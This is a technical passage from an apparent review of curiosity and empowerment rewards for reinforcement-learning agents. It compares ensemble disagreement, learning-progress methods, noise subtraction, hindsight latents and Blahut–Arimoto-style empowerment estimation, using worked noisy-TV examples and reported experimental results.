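$$\log \det (C + \sigma^2 d\, I)$$

where $d$ is the number of predicted features, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma^2$ is one estimate of the noise for the whole environment, taken from the average prediction's errors on training data. The determinant is large when the steps have high disagreement of different kinds, and small when the steps repeat each other.

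A standard matrix factorisation splits this objective into a reward for each step:

$$r_t = \log\Big( C_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{c}^\top (C_{<t} + \sigma^2 d\, I)^{-1} \mathbf{c} \Big)$$

Here $C_{<t}$ is the part of the matrix for the earlier steps, and $\mathbf{c}$ lists the overlaps between those steps and step $t$. The subtracted term is the disagreement that the earlier steps already account for, which is zero if there is no overlap. If step $t$ exactly repeats an earlier step, the expression in the large brackets falls to between $\sigma^2 d$ and $2\sigma^2 d$.

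In the hall, suppose $\sigma^2 d = 0.01$ and the networks predict brightnesses of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 for an untried button behind door P. The variance of these predictions is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 at door U. Their deviations from the mean are orthogonal to those at door U.

| Imagined plan | Sum of variances | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Door U twice | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.09 × 0.019 = 0.0017 |
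| Door U, then the button | 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.09 × 0.082 = 0.0074 |

Plan2Explore would choose to open door U twice. Conditional information gain prefers the plan that also tries the button. (Its variances divide by five instead of four, which is why door U contributes 0.08 + 0.01 to the determinant.)

Deriving this reward exposed a problem with treating five networks as the agent's entire set of beliefs. If one of the networks must be right, the agent only has to find out which. With hundreds of features, a single observation usually settles this, so later steps in the rollout provide no more information. In the door example, looking behind door U would also reveal what is behind every other door. Mathematically, the covariance matrix across all features and steps has rank at most $M - 1$ for $M$ networks, or 4 for five networks, however many features there are.

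$C_{jt}$ sums the covariances between matching features at steps $j$ and $t$ into a single number, instead of keeping a separate covariance for every pair of features. This raises the limit on the rank to the smaller of $T$ and $(M-1)d$. With 1,536 features and rollouts of 15 steps, the limit is 15, so each step can contribute separately to the objective. But the objective is no longer an upper bound on the information gain, and it misses correlations between different features.

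### Twelve tasks, with and without a noisy TV

*CIG* compared this reward with six others on the second version of Dreamer, with five runs per task. Six of the twelve tasks were in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent must, for example, fetch a key and unlock a door. The other six involved simulated robots. The agents received no task reward. The researchers counted how often the agents happened to complete the MiniGrid tasks and, in the robot tasks, how many of the possible robot positions or object arrangements they reached.

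Five of the twelve tasks had a noisy TV that the agent controlled. In MiniGrid, the "drop" action randomly recoloured the floor or an orb, which did not help with the task. ICM, RND, APT and E3B fell to almost no successes in all three noisy MiniGrid tasks. APT estimates the entropy of the visited states and rewards latent states far from their nearest neighbours, while E3B rewards states unlike those earlier in the same episode. Plan2Explore and conditional information gain kept succeeding throughout training, and conditional information gain did better than Plan2Explore on every noisy MiniGrid task.

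An ensemble was not enough by itself, though. Another competitor multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by E3B's, and it also fell to almost no successes.

Without the noise, the largest improvement over Plan2Explore in MiniGrid came in a chain of seven rooms, where conditional information gain had about ten times as many successes. It did not win everywhere:

- In a maze with locked and blocked doors, APT had about twice as many successes. This advantage disappeared when the noise was added.
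- In a simple scene with a drawer, a window, two buttons and a block, Plan2Explore and RND reached full coverage sooner.
- In a noisy puzzle with nine buttons, the product of Plan2Explore and E3B covered the most arrangements. It even did better than without noise, which the researchers could not explain.

In a test with a four-legged robot in a maze, removing the repair for the rank limit stopped progress early in training, while removing the correction for earlier steps only slowed it. Even late in training, that correction accounted for only 10% to 25% of the disagreement at the most uncertain steps.

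### How long the noise takes to fade

*CIG* reports that Plan2Explore covered less of the maze when the four-legged robot could change the colour of the walls than it did without this noise. This result makes it hard to fully accept the paper's claim that both ensemble methods are "immune to the distractor by construction".

The argument for immunity concerns what happens after unlimited data. Before that, each network has to estimate the average outcome from a limited sample. If the networks train on separate random resamples, their estimates after $n$ visits vary by roughly

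$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the true variance of the noise at that spot. Suppose the 16 pictures behind door T have evenly spaced brightnesses from 0 to 1, which gives a variance of 0.094. The reward is then about 0.009 after ten visits and 0.0009 after a hundred. It takes about 1,900 visits to fall to the 0.00005 of door K. Over the first thousand visits, the television yields about 0.7 in total, far less than the 94 it would yield under a squared-error reward, but more than the first looks at door U and all four buttons combined.

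A television therefore stays attractive until the number of visits exceeds its noise variance divided by the disagreement available elsewhere. The stronger the noise, the longer the agent stays. An ideal agent would avoid this problem because the information gained about an average depends on the number of samples, not the strength of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the $n$th visit yields about $1/(2n)$ nats. Plan2Explore loses this property when it assumes the same noise everywhere, because it doesn't divide the disagreement by the actual noise at each place.

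Disagreement also depends on how the networks are trained. A predictor that moves 1% of the way towards each new outcome never becomes more precise than an average of about 200 outcomes, so its predictions keep fluctuating. Plan2Explore's networks receive their data in different orders, so their fluctuations differ and can maintain a little disagreement at a television. In *CIG*'s experiments, all five networks received the same data and differed only in their starting weights. The predictions of such networks can converge sooner, but the average they converge to still contains the sampling error.

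All of these estimates assume the agent keeps returning to the same situation. If the latent state stores the current picture, the noise is also part of the networks' input. As with RND, static then makes every input look new, and the networks may disagree until they learn to ignore that part of the latent. This can take a lot of data. For a linear predictor with $p$ inputs, the prediction variance is roughly $p\sigma^2/n$, so a thousand irrelevant inputs require about a thousand times as many samples as one. This may partly explain why Plan2Explore did poorly in front of the driving videos in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

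Hou and colleagues reach a similar judgement about rewards for estimated uncertainty in general. The agents eventually escape from a noisy TV, but noise dominates early exploration and wastes many samples. An agent with a limited number of samples may never reach the point where the guarantee applies.

### Predictors that agree and are wrong

Disagreement can also be too low. The predictors share an architecture and much of their training data, so they may generalize to new situations in the same wrong way. In Plan2Explore, they also share a single latent state, so none of them can respond to anything the encoder leaves out.

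*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement tracks real errors, using five copies of a latent world model trained from different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.68 when the actions came from a task policy, which kept the models close to their training data, and 0.03 when the actions were random. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the actions separately. The relationship weakened as either became less familiar, which is a problem for exploration because an explorer needs reliable estimates in unfamiliar situations.

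The predicted futures also drifted towards the training data and away from what actually happened. This suggests that an ensemble can be confidently wrong when its models all predict a return to familiar states and so disagree little. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. The experiment covered one family of models and did not involve curious agents, which can correct some mistakes by collecting new data. But if the predictors agree about an unvisited place, a curious agent has little reason to go there and discover the mistake. Disagreement can also be misleadingly high in imagined rollouts, when the policy finds unrealistic latent states.

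A pattern that is too difficult for the predictors causes a similar failure. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' movements are extremely hard to predict, though not random, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could play with them forever. An agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement eventually moves on, because the predictors settle on the same average movement. If door T showed its pictures in a fixed order, predictors without memory would likewise settle on the average picture, and the agent would leave too early.

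## Learning progress and subtracting the noise

An ensemble keeps noise out of the reward by comparing several predictors. An agent with only one predictor can instead reward itself for improving its predictions, since it can't get better at predicting noise. Or it can estimate how much of each error comes from noise and subtract that amount.

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the same 1991 paper that described the noise problem. In the simplest version of his idea, which *Curiosity-Critic* describes, the reward is

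$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

$e_{\text{before}}$ is the model's prediction error on the latest outcome when it arrives, and $e_{\text{after}}$ is the error after one training step on that outcome.

### A test on the outcome just learned

The hall with four doors shows a flaw in this version. Suppose again that each picture is a list of fifteen 0s and a single 1, and that one training step moves the model's prediction 10% of the way towards the picture that appeared. The squared error on that picture then falls by 19%, whichever door the picture came from.

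| Visit | Progress at door U | Average progress at door T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Total over 50 visits | 0.94 | 9.3 |

The model never gets better at predicting the television behind door T, but it still earns a reward there, because each step moves its prediction towards the latest picture and the reward is computed on that same picture. In the long run, this reward averages $2\alpha\sigma^2$ per visit, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Smaller steps reduce it, but they also reduce the reward for the first visit to door U by almost the same factor.

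### Comparing an old model with a new one

The test should use outcomes that the model has not just trained on. Kim and colleagues start from an ideal reward, the prediction gain:

$$r = L_\mu(\theta) - L_\mu(\theta')$$

Here $L_\mu$ is the average error on a fixed set of test situations, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after training on new data. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the initial error minus the final error. If the model forgets something and later relearns it, the agent loses reward and then regains the same amount.

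An exploring agent rarely has such a test set because it does not yet know what its environment contains. Running the whole test at every step would also take too long, so practical versions measure progress on whatever the agent has just observed. This removes the protection against forgetting. If training on other doors erases the picture behind door U from the model, the agent loses no reward because it is somewhere else at the time, but it can earn another 0.94 by relearning the picture.

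A common method, δ-Progress, compares the current model with a stored copy from $\delta$ updates ago. If $\delta$ is small, the two models hardly differ, and the agent may give up on things that take a long time to learn. A large $\delta$ requires storing many copies. Kim and colleagues' alternative, γ-Progress, needs only one old model, whose weights slowly follow those of the new one:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 0.0005\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

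After each action, the agent computes the old model's error minus the new model's error on the latest observations and stores the result as a reward. It then trains the new model on batches of stored experience, moves the old model slightly towards the new one, and trains the policy.

At door T, both models predict roughly the average picture, so neither has a lasting advantage. With the 10% steps used above, the new model's predictions fluctuate more than the old model's, and the reward averages about −0.05, which slightly discourages the agent from watching the television.

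The first look behind door U brings no reward, because the old and new models predict the picture equally badly. If the new model then learns the picture at once, the reward jumps to nearly 0.94 and takes about 700 updates to fall by half, although there is nothing left to learn. These figures assume that averaging the weights also averages the predictions, which is only roughly true of a neural network. An old model that changes slowly helps the agent persist with difficult material, but it also prolongs the reward for easy material.

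### A good result and a bad one

Kim and colleagues put a curious agent in the middle of a virtual room, where it could turn to watch one of four corners. In one version, the corners contained a motionless ball, one moving back and forth, one moving at random and an "animate" behaviour, such as one ball chasing another. A harder version had three random balls and one animate behaviour. They tested how well each agent's world model predicted the animate behaviour, scoring it by the inverse of its final error.

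In the mixed room, γ-Progress scored 7.8 times as high as an agent that looked around at random, and in the noisy room it scored 13.8 times as high. δ-Progress scored 2.2 and 2.5 times as high as the random agent. An ensemble scored only 0.62 and 0.76 times as high, and it fixated on the noise in seven of eight tests because its members did not converge to the same average prediction.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ensemble, which had only three networks because of memory limits. The agents also received exact object positions instead of images, and the researchers told the model which objects influenced each other.

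Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, although three of them had also worked on γ-Progress. Their virtual infant could move around a room, swing its arms and hit balls. If it pointed at a ball or at a virtual caregiver for five time steps, the caregiver started a game.

| Reward | Episodes in which the infant started a game |
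|---|---|
| Random network distillation (RND) | 91% |
| Disagreement among ten networks | 87% |
| Prediction error | 73% |
| δ-Progress | 42% |
| Random actions | 39% |
| γ-Progress | 14% |

The world models from RND and disagreement also predicted other agents' experiences better than the one from γ-Progress. δ-Progress started few games but did well on that test, so an agent can learn a good model without starting many.

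The figure is probably low because rewarding progress directs an agent towards things it has already begun to learn. The games were worth learning about, but the model could not improve on them until the infant had started some. A similar problem arises with any skill that takes a long time to show results. If door T showed its pictures in a fixed order, and the model needed a thousand visits before its predictions began to improve, the agent would get no more reward for those visits than for watching static.

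### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that Hou and colleagues propose in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, does not store an old model at all. A second network predicts how large the old model's error would have been. Let $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ be the logarithm of the mean squared error of the predictor after its $\tau$-th update. The reward is

$$r_t = g^{(\tau)}(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}(o_{t+1}), \qquad g^{(\tau)} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_t^{(\tau-1)}\big]$$

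where $o_t$ is the observation and $g$ is the error model. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Act, observe the outcome and compute the predictor's log error.
2. Store the transition in a large buffer and the log error in a short queue of about a hundred entries.
3. Reward the agent with the error model's estimate minus the log error, or with zero if the queue is not yet full.
4. Train the policy on this reward plus any task reward.
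5. After every $N$ steps, train the predictor on the buffer and the error model on the queue.

The errors in the queue come from before the latest update, which is why the error model lags one version behind.

At door U, an update that halves the error earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the next visit. Because the reward is logarithmic, halving the error from 0.94 to 0.47 earns the same reward as halving it from 0.0002 to 0.0001, so the agent can keep earning that reward for ever smaller improvements. At door T, the error is the same for every picture, so the reward is zero once the predictor has learned to predict the average.

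However, noise usually produces errors of different sizes. Suppose the predictor predicts only the brightness of each picture, with the 16 values spread evenly from 0 to 1. It settles on 0.5. A nearly grey picture gives a reward of 3.6, and a black or white one gives −1.8. Across all 16 values, the rewards average zero, but a real 5% reduction in error gives a reward of only 0.05. The agent would need about 1,100 visits before the random error in its average reward fell to 0.05.

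### Is the reward monotone in information gain?

Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Their theorem assumes that the log-likelihood of the data $D$ is $-c \log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta)$ plus a constant, where $\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)$ is the mean squared error with parameters $\theta$. It concerns the reward

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}[\log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta)] - \log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta_D)$$

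where $p(\theta)$ describes the agent's beliefs before it sees the data and $\theta_D$ is, in practice, the model that fits the data best. The theorem proves that $r \geq \mathrm{IG}/c$, where IG is the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is.

The reward is still not monotone, because a larger information gain does not always bring a larger reward. One counterexample uses $c = 1$, logarithms to base 2 and an agent that considers four rules equally likely.

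| Result of an experiment | Information gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules fit equally well; the other two have 65,536 times the error | 1.0 bit | 8 |
| One rule fits; the other three have 256 times the error | 1.9 bits | 6 |

The agent learns nearly twice as much from the second result but receives less reward, and both results satisfy the theorem. Hou and colleagues prove that the reward has a lower bound proportional to information gain and vanishes when there is nothing to learn. These properties help against noise, but they do not ensure that more informative experiences receive more reward. The bound can also be very low. For $n$ observations with Gaussian noise, $c = n/2$, so after 1,000 observations an information gain of 1 nat guarantees a reward of only 0.002.

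A second theorem is meant to show that averaging over old models is necessary, because comparing $\theta_D$ with a single old model could give a negative reward. But the reward can be negative only if the old model fits the data better than $\theta_D$, which is impossible if $\theta_D$ is the best fit. A weaker argument for averaging is that a single old model that already fits best gives a reward of zero even if the agent's beliefs have changed, which violates the floor.

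The algorithm also differs from the quantity in the theorem. It averages the recent errors of one network, not the errors of many possible models, and its reward can be negative, as the black and white pictures show.

### How LPM performed

Hou and colleagues' first experiment used the handwritten digits from Pathak and colleagues' test, in which only the 1s lead to random digits. LPM's rewards for random and non-random transitions were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 steps. The rewards of an agent that subtracts predicted noise (described below) took about 400 steps to reach zero, and differed between the two kinds of transition until then. EDT, which rewards observations far in time from earlier ones in the episode, continued to give higher rewards for the random transitions.

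In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states and no task reward, LPM reached 1,434 states when one wall showed static and 1,340 when the "idle" action brought up a random photograph, the best coverage of any method in both cases. Without noise, EDT narrowly beat it, with 1,276 states against about 1,269. Averaged over the three conditions, LPM led the next best method by 7.6%.

The trade-off is clearest in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car moves back and forth in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

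| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracting predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME (learned distance between states) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

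Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise LPM covered 15 percentage points less than the ensemble. With noise, LPM led by 6 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five runs. An ensemble would be the better choice in a mostly predictable world, and LPM's advantage in a noisy one is still uncertain.

On Atari games with a task reward, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Random photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and hardly changed it in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but scored zero when noise was added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score well within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million.

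None of these progress experiments measured error on a learned latent state. Hou and colleagues predicted observations, and Kim and colleagues used object positions. This matters because a latent space changes during training. If every feature shrinks by 5%, squared errors fall by about 10%, and LPM would give a reward of about 0.10 everywhere, including in front of a television. To avoid this, a Dreamer-style agent would have to keep the latent space fixed between the two measurements, or at least correct for its changing scale.

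### Subtracting a predicted variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, keep prediction error as the reward but train the network to predict the size of the noise as well. For each entry of the next observation, one output gives the expected value $\hat s$ and another gives a variance $\hat\sigma^2$. The two outputs train together on

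$$\frac{(s - \hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \log \hat\sigma^2$$

A large variance makes errors cheaper in the first term but increases the second. The reward is the error that remains after subtracting the variance, averaged over all $D$ entries:

$$r = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \big[ (s_j - \hat s_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2 \big]$$

With $\lambda = \eta = 1$ and sums in place of averages, the reward for door T is up to 0.94 at first and zero once the network has learned the variance. The reward for door U is also up to 0.94 at first, but it may fade too early. The training loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error divided by $\lambda$, and that average includes errors due to ignorance. If the variance output adapts before the network has learned the picture, the agent treats its own ignorance as noise and the reward for door U disappears.

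Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate the two kinds of error cleanly and that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places. Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness.

Their variance-subtracting agent explored grid worlds of four and six rooms almost equally well with and without an action that filled about half of its view with random values. The same noise greatly reduced the coverage of an agent rewarded for prediction error alone. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the screen with a random photograph. The variance-subtracting agent beat agents using RND and inverse-dynamics features when this action was available, but both outperformed it when the action was removed. In these two games $\eta$ was 2, which would make the reward at a fully learned door T −0.94. The agent therefore had an incentive to avoid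 noise rather than just ignore it, which could hinder it when the way to a new place leads through an unpredictable one.

The Atari game *Bank Heist* contains a natural noisy TV. Driving out of a maze and back in moves the banks to random positions, and dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving, re-entering and dropping dynamite. It also scored well, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Subtracting the variance made the agent cover more of the maze but lowered its score.

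### A latent for what nobody could have foreseen

In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues move the noise into a separate latent variable. Their example is losing a bet on a die. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but someone who knows the rules can infer afterwards that the die did not show the winning number. Given that fact, the loss is no surprise.

After each step, a generator network looks at the situation $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and the outcome $x_{t+1}$ and produces a hindsight code $z$. A second network, $f$, then reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and the code. The reward is the average of

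$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\| x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t, z) \|^2 + \log \frac{p(z \mid x_t, a_t)}{p(z)}$$

Both networks are trained to reduce this quantity, while the policy is trained to find situations where it is high. The first term requires the code to include everything unpredictable about the outcome. The second term increases if the code can be predicted from the situation and action, which discourages the generator from including anything predictable in it.

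At door T, the code can record which picture appeared. If all 16 codes are equally common throughout the hall, knowing that the agent opened door T does not help predict the code, so both terms are zero. At door U, a code that recorded the picture would be the same on every visit, and the second term would be $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Training can remove these 4 bits by storing the picture in $f$ instead, and then the reward fades.

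A Dreamer-style model has a similar latent, but a reward based on the divergence between its posterior and prior stays at 4 bits at door T. The hindsight reward compares how likely the code is given the door with how common it is overall, so it excludes the surprise of the individual picture.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\lambda$, the reward is never less than the KL divergence of the world's true outcome distribution from the model's. The reward reaches zero with optimal parameters if the networks can represent the world exactly. In practice, another network estimates the second term by distinguishing the right code from a batch of others. This estimate is a lower bound on the true term, so the reward computed in practice can fall below the divergence. If the estimating network is too weak, the code can copy the outcome, which makes the reconstruction perfect everywhere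 and removes the agent's reward for learning.

The experiments added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, so the method has at least been tried on learned features. In a small maze, one action covered the agent's view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly, and RND also performed badly, but the hindsight version explored as well as it did without noise. Another test used *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action. With no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without the randomness, hindsight did not reduce performance.

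It also helped in most of the ten hard Atari games, but those results come from one run per game. In *Bank Heist*, the hindsight version scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, and Jarrett and colleagues treat the score as a sign of exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues' trapped driver scored well by going in and out of the same maze, so a high score may not indicate exploration.

### Learning where the error will stop falling

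*Curiosity-Critic* combines the two repairs. It starts from the total improvement that one training step brings across every transition the agent has visited. Computing this at each step would mean retesting the model on all of those transitions, but most terms cancel when the improvements are summed over training. If the error on one transition falls from 5 to 3, then 2, then 1, the improvements add up to $(5-3)+(3-2)+(2-1) = 5-1$. Without discounting, each visit therefore contributes the error at that moment minus the error at the end of training.

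The agent does not know the final error, so a small network called the critic, $\phi$, estimates it:

$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

At each step, the agent measures the world model's error ($e_{\text{before}}$), trains the model on the outcome, and measures the error again ($e_{\text{after}}$). The critic learns to predict $e_{\text{after}}$. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the reward there stays high, the agent returns, and the extra visits correct the estimate.

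The test used the 30-by-30 grid world whose noisy cells trapped RND when it received their pixels as input. Those cells filled half of the grid. In the other, learnable half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 on-off pixels. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
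| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, given the cell's coordinates | 2.22 |
| Random actions | 2.35 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the world model had finished learning. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent acting at random and 95% for an agent given the true noise level.

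Part of that remaining gap may come from the critic's training target, which is the error just after an update rather than the final error. A critic that predicted this target perfectly would, on average, give the same reward as one-step progress. The method's advantage must therefore come from averaging over many visits and similar cells, and from the critic's delay in following the model. Early in training, the critic's estimates for learnable cells rose along with the model's still-large errors, which reduced the reward for visiting those cells.

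The hall shows the same weakness. *Curiosity-Critic* uses the plain distance instead of its square, so the first look behind door U earns up to 0.97. With 10% training steps, the critic at door T settles about 8% below the true noise level, because it learns from the model's errors on pictures the model has just trained on. The television therefore keeps yielding about 0.1 per visit indefinitely, though smaller steps reduce this reward. If the model forgets what is behind door U, its error rises above the critic's estimate and the reward there returns. This usefully sends the agent back to relearn what was forgotten, but an agent that could cause the forgetting could collect the reward repeatedly.

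The grid has only 900 cells, and the world model receives each cell's coordinates directly, so the experiment does not test how a changing latent space affects the critic. It also leaves out ensembles because it compares only rewards that need a single world model.

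## Empowerment: definition and estimation on latent states

Once the agent has learned what the four buttons behind door P do, curiosity gives it no lasting reason to go back there. Empowerment does, because it measures how much the agent can control, whether or not there is anything left to learn.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing its actions and receives it some steps later through its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that any way of choosing the actions can get through it:

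$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(a^n; s' \mid s)$$

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $s$ is the state where it starts and $s'$ the state where it ends. The 2005 definition averages over starting states. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) added the version for a single state, which an agent needs to prefer some states to others.

The maximum is over everything the agent could do, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. In the basic definition, the agent also commits to the whole action sequence in advance, without reacting to what it sees. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong if the agent does react. A dealer stacks cards on a table, and a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, you can work out all ten waves from the stack,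 so the waves and the stack share 10 bits of information, even though the robot has no influence on the cards. If the robot chose its waves without looking at the cards, the waves and the stack would share no information.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, show that in a world without randomness the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. On an open grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 61 squares in five actions, which gives 5.9 bits. From the dead end of a narrow corridor, it can reach only 6, which gives 2.6 bits.

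The number of steps matters because some control appears only after several actions. In another of Belikov's examples, the agent observes nothing after its first action, and after its second it observes whether the two actions were different. Each action alone controls 0 bits, but the pair controls 1 bit.

### Why random pictures add nothing

Empowerment is the variety of the outcomes minus the randomness that remains once the action is known, when actions are chosen with the frequencies that maximize this difference. The table shows empowerment for different sets of buttons. A random button shows one of 16 pictures at random, and a fixed button always shows the same one of those 16.

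| Buttons | Variety (bits) | Randomness given the button (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed (door P) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One fixed, one random | 2.70 | 1.87 | 0.83 |
| Four random | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The four random buttons would give a surprisal reward of 4 bits per press forever, but no empowerment, because the picture does not depend on which button the agent pressed.

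In the mixed case, 15 of the 16 pictures can only come from the random button. The fixed picture usually comes from the fixed button, but the random button also shows it once in 16 presses on average. This ambiguity lowers empowerment by 0.17 bits compared with two fixed buttons. The random button is still useful to the agent as an alternative to the fixed one, but the variety of its pictures adds no further empowerment.

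Other agents can also add noise. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment drops when it interacts with a neighbour whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that this drop is enough to make the agent avoid collisions.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With four fixed buttons, the best distribution is obviously to press each equally often. For noisy channels, the standard way to find it is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of action $i$. The algorithm first computes how far that action's outcomes differ from the average outcomes:

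$$d_i = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_i) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s, a_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, p(s' \mid s, a_j)}$$

It then shifts probability towards the actions that are easier to recognise:

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\, 2^{d_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, 2^{d_j}}$$

When a fixed button and a random button each start with a probability of 50%, $d$ is 0.91 for the fixed button and 0.74 for the random one. The average, 0.829, is the first estimate of the capacity. The update raises the fixed button's probability to 52.9%, and further rounds settle at 53.3%, where $d$ is 0.831 for both buttons. An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, so the usual starting point is to give all actions equal probability.

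The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Five actions over 15 steps, the length of a typical Dreamer rollout, give about 30 billion sequences. The 17 actions of Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the game Crafter, give about $3 \times 10^{18}$ over the same 15 steps. If the outcomes are continuous, the sum over them becomes an integral that is hard to compute. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, add that an agent seeking empowerment would have to repeat the whole calculation for every state it might visit.

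### When the outcome is a latent state

A world model lets the agent try action sequences in imagination, and the model's memory supplies context. Suppose a switch elsewhere in the hall determines which of two buttons shows which of two pictures. An agent that remembers the switch's position has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that has no idea of the position has 0 bits, because as far as it can tell, each button is equally likely to show either picture. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the current state never lowers average empowerment.

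The encoder determines which outcomes count as different. If the four pictures behind door P have two main colours between them and the latent state keeps only the colour, the agent's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. Unneeded detail in the latent state affects empowerment less than it affects prediction error. If the latent state distinguishes all four pictures and also records a television next to the buttons, the true capacity is still 2 bits, although a learned estimator may need a lot of data to reach that value.

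A recurrent memory can also make empowerment look too high. In a Dreamer-style model, each memory update takes the last action as input, so the memory can record which button the agent pressed even if the button is dead. Four dead buttons would then have the same 2 bits of empowerment as door P. Klyubin and colleagues' definition allows this because the outcome can include the agent's own memory. But if empowerment is meant to measure control over the world, the outcome should be something that describes the world, such as the predicted image.

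### Guessing the action from the outcome

The first widely used learned estimator turns the problem round. Because mutual information is symmetric,

$$I(a; s' \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s', s)$$

The agent knows the first term, since it chose the distribution of actions. For the second, Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, train a network $q$ to guess the action sequence from its start and end states. It does the same job as the inverse model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, but here the quality of the guesses goes into the reward. Any such guesser gives a lower bound:

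$$I(a; s' \mid s) \geq \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s') - \log_2 p(a \mid s)\big]$$

The gap is the average KL divergence of the true action probabilities, given the outcome, from the guesser's. Training the guesser on the agent's experience closes the gap.

At door P, with all four buttons equally likely, a perfect guesser gives the full 2 bits. One that assigns 70% to the correct button gives $\log_2(0.7/0.25) = 1.49$ bits, and an untrained one that assigns 25% to every button gives 0. The estimate is therefore low wherever the agent has little experience, so an agent that follows it has no reason to find out what unfamiliar buttons do. With four random buttons, even the best guesser gives 0, and an overconfident one that always assigns 70% to a single button averages −0.62 bits. The bound can fail if the agent scores the guesser on its training examples, because the guesser may have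 memorised them.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the guesser and improving the distribution of actions, with a cap on the distribution's entropy to stop it diverging. This procedure is close to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and would reproduce its update if the guesser were exact and each new distribution were the best one for that guesser. The networks replace the table of probabilities, so the method doesn't need a model of the environment.

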